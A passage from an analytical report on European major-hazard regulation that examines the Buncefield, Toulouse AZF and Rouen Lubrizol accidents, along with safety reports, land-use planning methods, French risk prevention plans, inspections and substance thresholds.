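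### How far the authority had examined the report

The authority may not have finished assessing HOSL's safety report when the tank overflowed, but the evidence for this is thin. *Highlights of our Buncefield Discussion* (2018), the Joint Research Centre's notes of the 2018 exercise, records that HSE had not completed its assessment "despite 2+ (?) years" since HOSL submitted the report. The question mark is in the original. The participants suggested too few staff, a demanding approval process or low priority as possible reasons, also with question marks.

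If the notes are right, HOSL had waited at least two years for conclusions that the law required within a reasonable period. Faster conclusions might not have helped much, because HSE itself treated a pool fire as the worst credible case. Inspectors who compared the report with the bunds would have had a better chance of finding something wrong.

The investigation board reviewed how HSE and the Environment Agency had regulated the depot, and produced a 77-page report with 38 recommendations. SHP's *Undisclosed Buncefield report should be made public, says lawyer* (2011) reported that it was still unpublished in May 2011. The lawyer, Roy Tozer, had represented Total throughout the investigation but said he was not speaking for the company. He thought the public should be able to see how the regulators had performed. He had an obvious interest in drawing attention to them, but he had a point,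 because the regulators had written the official account of the causes themselves and had concentrated on the companies. HSE's *Response to the Buncefield incident* now lists the review among the documents available from the National Archives.

### What changed afterwards

The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board first recommended, on emergencies, that operators of similar depots plan for vapour cloud explosions and severe fires in several tanks, and that the authority make sure they did. It had also found that operators writing on-site emergency plans and the inspectors assessing them had guidance that didn't match, so an operator could follow its own guidance and still fail to meet the inspectors'. It asked the authority to revise the operators' guidance, and operators to review their plans against the new version. The authority says it also reworked how it regulates major hazards,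 based on the accident and ten years of experience with COMAH.

Changes to overfill protection began sooner. In February 2006 the authority sent a safety alert to about 1,100 COMAH operators, and its inspectors then visited all 108 fuel depots in Great Britain covered by the rules. A second alert in July warned users about the type of switch fitted to Tank 912. TAV added a pin that stopped the lever from dropping below the horizontal, so the switch would work even if no one fitted the padlock.

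The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) gave priority to keeping fuel in the tank, with high-integrity systems to prevent overfilling. The Board also wanted the industry to agree on common methods for deciding how reliable these systems must be. Process Engineering's *Buncefield board demands major safety changes* (2007) quotes Lord Newton's wish for "a more consistent response to broadly similar major hazard risks". HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* addressed the question of method by examining calculations like the one above.

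The official account of the causes also repeats two lessons from the Baker report on the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery. Protection systems should not rely on an operator to respond to alarms, and overfill protection should be independent of the equipment used for normal monitoring. In the example, a company that followed the first lesson would drop the factor of 1/10 for the operator, so it would need a switch that failed only 1 time in 1,000 to keep the result at one overflow in 10,000 years.

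The Process Safety Leadership Group, a joint body of trade associations, unions and regulators, turned the recommendations into detailed standards in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. The group's 2009 benchmarks cover overfill prevention, automatic shutdown and bunds, according to HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on*. Germany's regulators and industry also worked together to strengthen overfill protection after Buncefield, according to an article listed by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE).

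Planning advice was harder to settle. HSE had based its advice on a pool fire and on the presumption that site operators fully complied with safety law. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board thought the accident called this method into question for many fuel depots, and HSE began a review. HSE published research on revised planning arrangements around large petrol depots and on societal risk, which accounts for how many people one accident could harm. The board also asked HSE for its views on giving the likelihood of an accident a more explicit role in the advice, "taking into account all the measures in place". Planners would then rely more on safeguards, and at Buncefield two safeguards had been unreliable for months without managers noticing. The approach would therefore need regular checks that the measures still worked.

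### Are safety reports just paperwork?

HOSL's safety report is a good example of how such reports can become paperwork. A contractor wrote it. HOSL had no employees, and its board of directors met only twice a year and never scrutinised the report. The COMAH Competent Authority called some parts of it "aspirational", meaning that they described the site as it should have been. For instance, HOSL stated in the report that it had critically reviewed its list of safety-critical parts, but the list was inaccurate and had no real rationale.

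Independent audits of HOSL's management systems had not helped either, because the auditors checked whether a system existed, not whether anyone used it or whether it was any good. A contractor who has to satisfy an authority also has a reason to describe the site as meeting the codes, and an inspector who stays in the office cannot easily check whether it does.

The investigators blamed the way HOSL had used the report. "A safety report is not a chore to satisfy the regulator," they wrote, and they thought HOSL had missed an ideal opportunity to look critically at its own systems. If HOSL had checked the detailed design of its bunds while preparing the report, it would have seen that the joints did not meet the codes. The report also required a formal review whenever the site replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out when the new switch arrived in 2004. That review would have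 been the obvious time to ask what the padlock was for. The investigators also thought that the explosion might well not have happened if the site had followed the loss control manual from Total's head office.

This answers the claim that the analysis is useless, but critics can still object that the law lets operators write a report without doing the analysis. HOSL had the right written rules but did not follow them. Some faults also could not have been caught by any report. The gauge began to stick in August 2005, less than four months before the accident. With a review only every five years, only a working fault log was likely to alert a manager in time.

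The criminal case showed that submitting a report is not enough to satisfy the law. A court convicted HOSL of failing to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents, the British version of the duty now in Article 5, and fined it £1 million. Fines for Total, HOSL and the pipeline operator, including those for pollution, came to £4.35 million, and Motherwell was fined £1,000. With costs, the five convicted companies had to pay almost £10 million, less than 1% of the estimated damage. Tozer likewise concluded that operators could not rely on the authority to make their sites safe, because the duty was theirs.

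On the twentieth anniversary, HSE's chief executive, Sarah Albon, said in *Buncefield 20 years on* that the investigations, new standards and closer work with industry had left "a legacy that continues to protect people and places today". HSE is judging its own work. Much of what it credits consists of specific engineering and management standards, which leave each operator less room to argue in its own report that an old switch is good enough. That supports part of the critics' case, although inspectors can use the same standards to test an operator's claims.

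Poor safety management also occurs in places where the Directive does not require safety reports. Investigators found similar failures at Texas City and at the Longford gas plant in Australia, the site of a 1998 explosion. At Longford, too, shift handovers were poor, the site lacked engineers, and managers did not review changes properly.

One accident is not enough to tell how many others safety reports have prevented. A fairer test than comparing the tiers as a whole would be to compare sites just above the upper-tier quantity with sites just below it, because the hazards at those sites are nearly the same. But few of the 442 major accidents in the Commission's count are likely to have happened at such sites.

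## Toulouse: land-use planning around existing plants

The AZF fertiliser plant in Toulouse was an upper-tier site, and its operator had written nine safety studies, none of which covered the building that exploded on 21 September 2001. The city had by then grown around the plant, and the explosion killed people outside it, in a college, a vehicle workshop and an office. The accident led the European Union to tighten its list of dangerous substances, and France to pass a law about homes already too close to dangerous plants.

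### A heap of rejected nitrate

The plant belonged to Grande Paroisse, part of the oil group TotalFinaElf. It made ammonium nitrate, which farmers use as fertiliser and quarries mix with fuel oil to make an explosive. Nitrate with the wrong grain size or composition went to building 221-222, where it lay in bulk until other factories could recycle it. In *Usine de la société Grande Paroisse à Toulouse*, Barthélemy, Hornus and colleagues (2001) reported that the building had a permit for 500 tonnes and held 300 to 400 on the day of the explosion. The French environment minister had given them a month to investigate.

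At 10:17 part of the heap detonated. The inspectors estimated from the damage that 40 to 80 tonnes of nitrate had exploded with the force of 20 to 40 tonnes of TNT. The explosion left a crater 65 metres long and 7 metres deep.

The explosion killed 31 people, according to *Explosion in the AZF fertilizer plant*, a file kept by BARPI, the French government's bureau for industrial accidents. Twenty-one died at AZF, one at the SNPE chemical works across the river, and nine elsewhere, including a student at a college 500 metres away. The local authority had counted 2,442 people in hospital by mid-October, and more than 8,000 saw their doctors about acute stress. The blast damaged 25,550 homes, over 11,000 of them seriously. Insurers put the cost at €1.5 to €2.3 billion.

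A gas leak could have killed many more people. Four rail wagons of chlorine and twenty of ammonia stood more than 400 metres south of the explosion, where buildings shielded them. If a wagon had burst, residents could not have sheltered from the gas indoors, because the blast had already broken their windows.

The court's experts concluded in 2006 that somebody had tipped nitrate mixed with a swimming-pool chemical, sodium dichlorocyanurate, onto the heap about 20 minutes before the explosion. The trial court acquitted Grande Paroisse and the plant's manager in 2009. An appeal court convicted them in 2012, France's highest court ordered a retrial, and a second conviction became final in 2019.

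### What the operator had studied

Rejected nitrate can be much more dangerous than the product that passes inspection. Fertiliser makers want large, dense grains, which dissolve slowly in the soil and are hard to detonate. Small, porous grains detonate more easily, so explosives makers produce them. Traces of fuel or chlorine compounds also make the material less stable. Yet Le Déaut (2002) pointed out in a parliamentary inquiry report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête*, that the French rules required less monitoring of rejects than of good fertiliser. Building 221-222 had no fire detectors, although the plant's permit required them. Contractors ran it, and witnesses told the inquiry that nobody kept a register of what went in and out.

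The operator's only study of solid ammonium nitrate dated from 1990, with an update in 1995. It covered a different store, I4, which could hold 15,000 tonnes of standard fertiliser. The operator reviewed 17 accidental ammonium nitrate explosions worldwide and concluded that their circumstances could not arise with fertiliser that met European standards in a normally run store. It believed that only a fairly powerful detonator could set the material off, so it left detonation out of its scenarios.

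That argument depended on the fertiliser meeting the standard, but the material in building 221-222 was there because it had not met it. A study of that building would have needed different assumptions. Such a study may have been planned, since in June 2001 the inspectorate reminded the plant's director of a promise to deliver a study of the manufacture and storage of nitrates by the end of the year.

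The authorities had made the same assumption as the operator. BARPI records that neither the inspectorate nor outside experts had chosen detonation as a scenario. Inspectors visited the plant regularly but concentrated on chlorine and ammonia, which they thought more dangerous. Under the 1996 Seveso directive, nitrate that did not meet the fertiliser standard made a site upper-tier at 2,500 tonnes, whereas many explosives did so at 200. Barthélemy and colleagues concluded that whoever set the figure for nitrate had considered only fire and toxic fumes.

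### How the city reached the plant

Toulouse repeatedly moved dangerous works away from its people, then grew out towards the new sites. Its gunpowder factory moved south along the river after explosions in 1781, 1816 and 1840. The fertiliser plant opened in 1924 "away from the main urban development", according to EU Monitor's *Directive 96/82/EC(SEVESO II)*, a Council note written after the accident. In the middle of the century, a psychiatric hospital was almost its only neighbour. Between 1949 and 1974, the state powder works leased or sold surplus land for social housing, student residences, a training centre and industrial estates.

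The authorities did not try to stop development around the three chemical plants in the south of Toulouse until the late 1980s. In 1989 they drew a protection zone of about 550 hectares around the plants and a wider zone for emergency planning. By 2001 more than 1,000 people were in the protection zone and 16,000 in the emergency zone. The explosion that year affected about 3,000 hectares.

The rules inside the protection zone were fairly loose, and Barthélemy and colleagues identified several ways of getting round them. The retailer Darty turned a car repair shop into an appliance store in 1986 or 1987, while officials were discussing the zone. It needed planning permission only for the new shopfront, so nobody had to consider how many more people the store would bring to the site. BARPI notes that an appliance store 320 metres from the explosion collapsed, with casualties.

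In 1992 a nightclub less than 200 metres from the SNPE works got permission to expand because its architect certified that capacity would rise only from 500 people to 502, although the club was licensed for 300. The architect then recalculated and said the same project would reduce capacity from 400 to 369. Officials also agreed to widen the ring road inside the zone, on the grounds that smoother traffic would be safer. By 2000 more than 100,000 vehicles a day were using the road.

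Since 1987, French authorities had been able to restrict building around plants on new sites and make the operator compensate the landowners. They rarely used this power, because companies mostly built new units on old sites. Around existing plants, owners usually got no compensation, which made the restrictions unpopular with residents and mayors. Le Déaut thought this resistance might have influenced where officials drew some of the zones.

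### Ten tonnes instead of 350

The European Union's *Directive 2003/105/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) gave rejected ammonium nitrate its own entry in Annex I. It cut the lower-tier threshold from 350 tonnes to 10 and the upper-tier threshold from 2,500 tonnes to 50. The entry, still in force, covers material rejected during manufacture, nitrate being returned by users because it no longer meets the specification, and fertilisers that fail a detonation test. The French inspectors had asked for rejects to be treated as explosives, and the new thresholds came close to that. The directive also responded to a fireworks explosion at Enschede in the Netherlands and a cyanide spill at Baia Mare in Romania, both in 2000.

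The new entry would not have changed AZF's tier. The plant could hold more than 6,000 tonnes of ammonia, about thirty times the upper-tier quantity, so it already had every duty the law could impose. But it had no study of the shed that held the rejects. A separate entry helps indirectly, because an operator who finds six times the upper-tier quantity of rejects in one shed would find it hard to leave that shed out of the safety report. The entry matters more to smaller sites, such as a recycling works that keeps 60 tonnes of rejects and little else.

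The preamble also says the Directive should not apply to end users, such as farmers, who are temporarily keeping nitrate that has spoiled since delivery and is waiting for removal. A barn holding 60 tonnes can therefore be outside the Directive, even though the same amount would make the recycling works upper-tier. The exemption spares farms from writing safety reports, but a barn may well be a worse place to keep the material.

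### What Article 13 requires

Article 13 of the current Directive covers housing near existing plants, which a lower threshold does not address. It keeps most of the 1996 rules on land use and the changes made in 2003. It requires member states to control the location of new establishments, changes to existing ones, and new development nearby that could increase the risk or consequences of a major accident. Development includes roads and public buildings as well as homes.

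States must also take account of the long-term need to keep "appropriate safety distances" between establishments and places where people live or gather. The duty applies to major roads and railways only as far as possible. Planning authorities must be able to get technical advice on the risks before they decide.

The article sets no minimum distance or maximum risk, and it does not require states to remove buildings that are already too close to a plant. For existing establishments, states must consider additional technical measures so that the risks to people and the environment do not increase. Suppose a city is considering a tram stop 300 metres from an ammonia tank. It could reject the stop, or the operator could build a second wall around the tank to offset the risk from bringing more people nearby. If the city leaves the area as it is, the article gives existing residents very little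 protection.

The EU Court of Justice explained how binding the duty is in *Land Hessen v Franz Mücksch* (C-53/10), a judgment of 15 September 2011 on the equivalent article of the 1996 directive. Mücksch wanted to build a garden centre in a commercial area of Darmstadt, near a Merck plant that used chlorine. An expert report had found that the land was within the area an accident at the plant could endanger. No local plan had dealt with the risk, and German building law required the permit office to grant a permit if the building fitted in with its surroundings.

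The Court held that authorities issuing permits must consider distances, even when they have no discretion. This duty did not by itself require the city to refuse the garden centre, because "take account" leaves authorities room to weigh the distance against other considerations. But national law may not force an authority to grant a permit when nobody has assessed the risk of building there, either in a local plan or in the individual decision. The German courts then had to decide what distance was appropriate for the garden centre.

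The judgment requires an authority to consider the risk from a nearby plant before it permits a building, but the authority may still approve the building. This gives less protection than a fixed distance would, but it would still make a case like Darty's hard to defend, because nobody raised the number of customers in that case.

### Three ways to draw the line

Countries have mainly used three methods to decide the appropriate distance: modelling the worst accident, calculating each person's risk, or looking up a standard distance in a list.

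#### Distances from consequences

Under the consequences method, which France used in 1989, an operator chose severe accidents and modelled how far their effects would reach. The authorities then restricted building within the distance at which, in principle, at least 1% of the people present would die. They used the distance for irreversible injuries to plan further out. These distances did not depend on how often an accident might happen, so nobody had to estimate failure rates.

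The result depends heavily on which accident the operator chooses. Shortly after the explosion, Ineris recalculated the distances for the Toulouse plants. Le Déaut set its figures beside those of 1989:

| Plant | Accident assumed in 1989 | Lethal distance | Accident assumed in 2001 | Lethal distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grande Paroisse (AZF) | Broken ammonia connection | 894 m | Chlorine wagon bursts | 2,625 m |
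| SNPE | Broken phosgene pipe | 600 m | Broken phosgene pipe | 3,350 m |
| Tolochimie | Phosgene leak | 990 m | Phosgene leak at a reactor | 3,450 m |

For AZF, most of the difference comes from assuming a wagon that loses 65 tonnes of chlorine at once instead of a leaking pipe. The toxicity limits, assumed weather and dispersion models had also changed. In 1989 the officials had used different standards for different gases. For chlorine they used the limit for irreversible injury, but for phosgene they drew the line where half the people exposed would die, which gave about 900 metres. The limit for irreversible injury would have given more than 2,000 metres for phosgene.

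Barthélemy and colleagues suspected that some of these choices were meant to avoid distances that planners could never enforce. They knew of another fertiliser plant with a lethal zone of 4,500 metres, five times the figure for ammonia at Toulouse. The motive was understandable, because a zone based on the new figures would have contained tens of thousands of people, which the inspectors themselves called unrealistic.

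#### Individual risk

The Dutch method starts with the risk to one person at one spot. An analyst lists the accidents that could reach the spot, multiplies the yearly frequency of each by the chance that it would kill someone there, and adds the results. The calculation assumes the person is always there and unprotected. For homes and other vulnerable buildings, the Dutch limit is a one-in-a-million chance of death per year (10⁻⁶).

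Take a house near a plant where two accidents are possible. A pipe may break 10 times in a million years, with an 8% chance of killing someone at the house. A tank may burst 5 times in a million years, with a 30% chance. In deaths per million years, the risk is

(10 × 0.08) + (5 × 0.30) = 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3

This is more than twice the limit. If the operator then makes a burst tank ten times rarer, for instance with a better relief system, the sum becomes

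(10 × 0.08) + (0.5 × 0.30) = 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95

The house is now within the limit, although neither it nor the tank has moved. The relief system does not change the plant's tier, but here it can determine whether someone may build a house.

The operator has to choose the right measure. Making the pipe break ten times less often would leave the risk at 1.58, which is still too high. The measure also has to work as well as the operator claims, which the overfill switch at Buncefield did not. If the relief system makes a burst tank only five times less likely, the risk at the house is 1.1, which is over the limit again.

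Many people in France distrusted this method for similar reasons. Le Déaut reports fears that operators would relax their efforts, that danger distances would shrink and that mayors would grant building permits too easily. But the French method also involved judgements about probability. In theory it excluded no accident, however unlikely, but Le Déaut observed that operators left out those they thought very improbable, including the detonation of ammonium nitrate.

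Individual risk is the same for a cottage as for a school with 500 pupils on the same spot, so the Dutch authorities also consider societal risk. Their traditional guide value for a plant lowers the acceptable frequency of an accident a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in deaths. It allows an accident with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years, and one with a hundred or more once in 10 million years.

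#### Generic distances

Germany's Commission on Process Safety, which advises the federal government, recommended standard distances in 2010 for planners who do not yet know the details of a plant. It sorted common substances into four classes, with distances of 200, 500, 900 and 1,500 metres. Chlorine is in the 1,500-metre class. These are consequence distances, calculated by modelling a typical leak, roughly the size of a hole in a 25-millimetre pipe. When planners know the details of the plant, an expert can calculate a distance for that site, which may be shorter or longer.

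A list of standard separation distances is quick and cheap to use, and it leads neighbouring towns to treat similar plants alike. It is also crude, because a well-protected chlorine store and a neglected one start with the same distance of 1,500 metres.

The table applies the three methods to the house in the example, supposing that it stands 600 metres from a chlorine plant.

| Method | Before the new relief system | After it |
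|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Too close: a burst tank could kill 30% of people there | Too close: the accident is rarer but just as deadly |
| Individual risk | Too close: 2.3 against a limit of 1 | Acceptable: 0.95 |
| Generic distance | Too close: 600 m instead of 1,500 | Too close, unless an expert study supports a shorter distance |

The individual-risk method has a clear advantage in a town that is already built up, because operators get credit for making the plant safer when the houses cannot be moved. It is also the easiest method to get wrong without anyone noticing. If a consequence distance is too short, outsiders can at least question the named accident it is based on.

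If the analyst had left out the detonation, no method of measuring distances would have helped at Toulouse, but a storage limit might have, because it applies whether or not an operator believes that its own heap can explode. Le Déaut describes German regulations that required fertiliser that could detonate to be stored in cells of no more than 25 tonnes, separated by walls, with safety distances for quantities above 1 tonne. The regulations were more lenient with manufacturers, who could store it in bulk.

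### The French prevention plans

France's law of 30 July 2003 created the technological risk prevention plan, known by its French initials, PPRT. A plan covers the area around one or more existing upper-tier plants. It can provide for changing or removing existing buildings, which Article 13 does not require. The prefect, who represents the state in each department, draws up the plan with the operators, the local councils and a committee that includes residents. The plan then goes to a public inquiry before the prefect approves it.

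1. The operator reduces the risk at source. It has to take all the measures that its safety study shows to be necessary and affordable. If a further measure would cost less than buying out the neighbours it would protect, the state, the operator and the local authorities can pay for that measure together.
2. Officials map what remains. For heat, blast and toxic gas, they combine the severity of the effects at each point with their probability and speed. The result is a scale of seven hazard levels, from low to "very strong plus".
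3. The prefect decides what happens to buildings. In the most dangerous zones the authorities can expropriate owners. In slightly less dangerous ones, an owner may stay but has the right to make the local authority buy the property. The operator, the state and the local authorities share the cost.
4. Further out, owners have to strengthen their homes. They might fit windows that do not shatter, or seal a room in which the family could wait for a gas cloud to pass. The law limits the compulsory work to 10% of the property's value, and to €20,000 for a private owner.

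The plan also restricts new building throughout the area.

The method is a compromise between consequences and probability, and safeguards can change the map considerably. Officials may leave out an accident expected less than once in 100,000 years if that estimate depends on a passive safeguard, such as a thick wall. They may also leave it out if the estimate depends on at least two technical safeguards and stays that low when one of them fails. The tank in the example is expected to burst once in 200,000 years, so it could be left out even before the operator improves it. The French map would then show only the broken pipe, whereas a Dutch analyst would also have to count the tank, which accounts for about two thirds of the risk to the house.

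The condition about a failed safeguard is sensible because it keeps an operator from relying on a single switch. Barthélemy and colleagues had wanted to go further, arguing that studies should always include the accident that happens when active devices fail, because such devices never reduce a risk to zero. They admitted that this was awkward for inspectors, who had to persuade an operator to install a device before telling the operator to ignore it in the study.

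#### Slow work on homes

France had 702 upper-tier establishments in 2025, according to the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Bilan de l'action 2025 de l'inspection des installations classées* (2026). There are fewer plans than plants because one plan can cover several neighbouring plants and newer sites come under different rules. AMARIS, the association of local authorities with such plants nearby, counted 378 approved plans in 800 municipalities with 9 million inhabitants in its *PPRT, les collectivités à l'heure du premier bilan*. The 9 million figure probably includes whole towns, not just the people inside danger zones, because it averages more than 11,000 people per municipality.

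Approving the plans took far longer than the legislators had expected. For example, a court annulled the plan at Saint-Genis-Laval, near Lyon, in 2018, and the prefect approved a new version only in September 2025, according to DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes (2026), the region's environmental authority. Le Déaut had warned in 2002, before the law passed, that such plans would be complicated and might need constant revision, because a new safety study at any one plant could change the map. The inquiry preferred to extend the compensated restrictions to existing plants.

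Buying people out is slow as well. In the Rhône department, which includes Lyon and has ten plans in force, the state has committed a little over €41 million to land measures and paid nearly €20 million of it. It spent €3.6 million in 2025, and at that rate paying the rest would take about six more years.

The compulsory work on homes has gone worst. In August 2026 the member of parliament Corbière told the government, in *Maintien du soutien financier de l'État aux travaux prescrits par les PPRT*, that only a very small share of the homes concerned had had it done, years after nearly all the plans were approved. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, also found that owners and authorities had carried out too few of the required measures.

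Money is part of the reason, even though subsidies can cover 90% of the cost. Operators and local authorities each pay 25%, and a tax credit covers 40%. For work that costs €20,000, the owner eventually pays €2,000 but may first have to find €10,000 and wait for the tax office to return €8,000. Owners may also feel that they should not have to pay anything for protection from a danger somebody else created.

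AMARIS (2024) judged that the plans had produced limited effects after twenty years. It complained that the state wanted to hand the work to local authorities, which lacked the money and engineers for it, and that residents had lost interest. AMARIS represents those authorities, so it has a reason to want the state to keep paying, but its complaint fits what the auditors found. In early 2026, after an explosion at the Elkem silicone works in Saint-Fons, south of Lyon, killed two employees, the local member of parliament asked in the Assemblée nationale about the state's gradual withdrawal from paying for such plans. A single plan covers the plant's area, which includes all or part of seven municipalities.

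The tax credit is due to end on 31 December 2026. Owners under plans approved before 2016 have until 1 January 2027 to finish the work, and other owners have eleven years from the date of approval. Corbière asked whether the government would extend the credit or replace it with direct funding. Without either, an owner who does €20,000 of work in 2027 will pay €10,000 instead of €2,000.

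## Rouen: inspections, stock records and sites below the thresholds

The Lubrizol chemical plant in Rouen had one of these plans, which the prefect approved in March 2014. To reduce the risk at source, the company removed two tanks of liquefied petroleum gas that stood between its plant and the warehouses next door. On 26 September 2019, a fire started close to the boundary between the two sites and burned about 9,500 tonnes of goods across both. Lubrizol was an upper-tier establishment, and inspectors visited it several times a year. The warehouses belonged to NL Logistique, a subsidiary of the transport company Normandie Logistique, and inspectors had no programme for visiting them.

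### A fire on both sides of the boundary

The Lubrizol plant opened in 1954 and makes additives for engine oils and other lubricants. It is about 3 kilometres from the centre of Rouen, and the nearest homes are a few dozen metres away. The French government asked a team of senior engineers to analyse the fire. Their report, *L'incendie « Lubrizol / NL Logistique » du 26 septembre 2019 à Rouen* (Chevet, Homobono and colleagues, 2020), found that Lubrizol and NL Logistique were business partners as well as neighbours. NL Logistique stored some of Lubrizol's finished products, which could make up about half of the goods in its warehouses.

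At 2:39 a.m. a shift worker at Triadis, a waste-treatment company on the far side of the warehouses, saw flames above the roofs and called the fire brigade. Lubrizol's own alarm went off only because the fire destroyed a manual call point in its outdoor storage yard. BARPI's *Incendie sur deux sites industriels aux zones d'entreposage mitoyennes* (2020) explains that the yard had no automatic fire detection and that Lubrizol relied on patrols to notice a fire there. When the firefighters arrived 13 minutes after the call, the flames were 20 metres high.

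The yard held about 1,700 plastic containers of 1,000 litres each. Heat melts these containers, and the fire then heats the escaping liquid until it burns too. Firefighters compared the advancing liquid to lava. Open drains meant to carry spills and rainwater to a basin helped spread it. Sprinklers protected one large building, A5, until about 4:15, when the plant's reserve of 2,000 cubic metres of water ran out. Firefighters eventually used more than 20,000 cubic metres, some of it pumped from the Seine. Chevet and colleagues found that the reserve and the basins had complied with the rules, but that the rules were based on a much smaller fire.

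The fire was under control by early afternoon. Nobody died or was seriously hurt. In less than an hour, Lubrizol's staff and the firefighters had moved a stock of phosphorus pentasulphide, which gives off toxic gases when it decomposes in heat or touches water. The smoke plume was 22 kilometres long, and soot fell up to 100 kilometres away. In the three weeks after the fire, 254 people went to emergency departments with complaints they linked to it, and nine of them stayed in hospital for a few days. Farmers lost 10 million litres of milk because the authorities temporarily banned its sale.

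### Oils that did not count as flammable

About 5,250 tonnes burned at Lubrizol and 4,250 in the warehouses. About 1,690 tonnes of the goods in the warehouses were Lubrizol's, and most of the rest was gum for the food industry.

Very little of this counted as flammable under the Directive, which puts a liquid in that category only if its flash point, the lowest temperature at which it gives off enough vapour to ignite, is 60°C or lower. According to BARPI, fewer than 10 tonnes of the liquids on site had flash points below 60°C. A few hundred tonnes had flash points between 60 and 93°C, and the great majority had flash points above 93°C. Such oils are hard to light, but once a fire has heated them they can burn as fast as liquids classed as flammable.

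Lubrizol was in the upper tier because some of its products are toxic to aquatic life. Chevet and colleagues say it entered that tier in 2009 because of the summation rule, whereas BARPI says the plant exceeded several individual thresholds after they changed. On either account, the plant did not enter the upper tier by expanding. BARPI counts 584 tonnes of these substances among the products in the fire, nearly three times the upper-tier quantity of 200 tonnes. Their toxicity did some harm that day, when part of the firefighting water reached a harbour basin and killed fish. But the main event was a fire, and the combustibility of the oils that fed it contributed almost nothing to the site's tier. If the same oils had been harmless to aquatic life and had no other listed hazard, a site could have held 9,500 tonnes of them without coming under the Directive.

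Chevet and colleagues talked to inspectors and industrialists, looked at insurers' requirements, and concluded that many people in the field underestimated the fire risk of these liquids. They proposed a new threshold in French law for liquids with flash points above 93°C. For example, a full permit would be required for 2,500 tonnes or more.

### What the danger study left out

As an upper-tier site, Lubrizol had a danger study, the core of a French safety report. The study did not analyse a fire spreading through the outdoor stores, which a burning forklift truck or a fire next door could have started. The consultant who prepared the study estimated the likelihood of such a fire at about 1 in 1,000 a year without robust safeguards, which is high for an accident of this size.

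The study modelled a fire that engulfed building A5, but set it aside as very unlikely because of the sprinklers. The sprinklers worked until the water ran out. On the night of the fire, the prefect still used the modelling to decide where people should stay indoors.

Chevet and colleagues criticised the study for treating events as independent when one could cause another, the same error that makes an overfill calculation too optimistic. It also gave too much credit to weak safeguards such as the patrols. They thought the study concentrated on accidents that could kill people outside the fence because these determine the zones in a prevention plan. Once the calculated risks were acceptable, nobody looked for cheap improvements such as a camera in the yard or metal drums instead of plastic containers. The part on storage and utilities alone was 900 megabytes, which made it hard for inspectors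 to examine and for the operator to use.

### A warehouse in the wrong category

French law has its own thresholds for sites the Directive does not cover. A covered warehouse for combustible goods needs a declaration to the authorities from 5,000 cubic metres, a simplified permit called registration from 50,000, and a full permit from 300,000. NL Logistique had about 82,000 cubic metres, so it should have been registered, but the authorities had it on file as a declared site.

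The warehouses had a permit from 1953. France created the category for covered warehouses in 1992 and the registration procedure in 2010. Each time, existing sites could continue under their acquired rights if the operator made itself known to the prefect. NL Logistique did not report that its category had changed, and officials did not find out. As a result, no technical safety requirements applied to the warehouses, and their operator never had to produce a danger study. The warehouses had smoke detectors and a remote monitoring service, but no sprinklers, no water reserve, nothing to contain burning liquid and nobody on site at night.

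A threshold in cubic metres is as easy to check as one in tonnes, but nobody checked it. The Senate inquiry's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête chargée d'évaluer l'intervention des services de l'État* (Bonfanti-Dossat and Bonnefoy, 2020) explains why. France has about 450,000 declared sites and no inspection programme for them. Inspectors visit only after an accident, a complaint or a serious breach found by an outside checking body, so a site can stay in the wrong category indefinitely.

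The warehouses' status under the Directive also depended on what Lubrizol sent there. They would have been lower-tier with 100 tonnes of products in category E1 (very toxic to aquatic life). BARPI's figure of 584 tonnes is not broken down between the two sites, so it is unclear whether the warehouses held 100 tonnes.

Lubrizol had recently discussed buying all or part of the warehouse site. If it had bought the whole site, the warehouses would have become part of an upper-tier establishment, even with the same drums in the same places, because one operator would have controlled both sides of the boundary. The safety report, emergency plans and inspection programme would then have had to cover the warehouses.

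### More than thirty inspections

Article 20 of the Directive normally requires inspectors to visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years. They must systematically examine the operator's equipment, organisation and management, and check that the operator can show it has taken appropriate measures. They must also visit as soon as possible after a serious complaint, accident, near miss or breach of the rules.

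Under the article, the authority has four months after a visit to send the operator its conclusions and the actions it requires. It must then ensure that the operator takes those actions within a reasonable period. If inspectors find an important breach, they must return within six months.

Inspectors visited Lubrizol far more often than this minimum. They came more than thirty times between 2013 and 2019 to look at accident risks, emergency exercises and neighbours' complaints about smells. The last visit before the fire, on 6 September 2019, dealt mainly with the production units. The fire burned the storage area and left those units undamaged.

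An inspection on 19 April 2019 had found that Lubrizol's firefighting plan lacked information that a ministerial order of October 2018 required. The authorities reminded the company by letter, but the information was still missing on 8 November, six weeks after the fire, when the prefect served a formal notice. If inspectors had treated this as an important breach, Article 20 would have required them to return by 19 October, which was also after the fire. Bonfanti-Dossat and Bonnefoy did not blame the missing information for what happened, but they thought such weaknesses could make an accident worse in other circumstances. They also thought the process from a national instruction to a penalty was too long to deter anyone. The maximum administrative fine was €15,000, plus up to €1,500 for each further day.

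In July 2019 the prefect had also approved Lubrizol's request to store about 600 tonnes more. The company had not yet used this permission.

In January 2013 a batch of product at the plant decomposed and released mercaptans, which are foul-smelling sulphur gases. In their review of the 2019 crisis, *Retour d'expérience après l'incendie d'un site industriel à Rouen en septembre 2019* (Allot, Assemat and colleagues, 2020), five government inspectorates found that the authorities and others involved had not fully learned the lessons of the 2013 incident. After the 2019 fire, the same product began to decompose in about 1,300 heated drums, which took four months to deal with.

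More visits to Lubrizol would probably have made little difference unless inspectors had spent them on the storage yard. At the warehouses, a single visit could have revealed that they were in the wrong category. But inspections at French industrial sites of all kinds fell by 28% between 2003 and 2018, from 25,121 to 18,196, even though the number of inspectors' posts rose. The environment ministry attributed the fall to reorganisations and new tasks, including the prevention plans that followed the Toulouse explosion.

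### Listing what had burned

On the morning of the fire, the authorities did not know exactly which products were burning or in what quantities. The figure for Lubrizol's site was public by 1 October, five days later. There were more than 600 different products, and according to Bonfanti-Dossat and Bonnefoy, it took three submissions before public bodies had usable lists of the substances.

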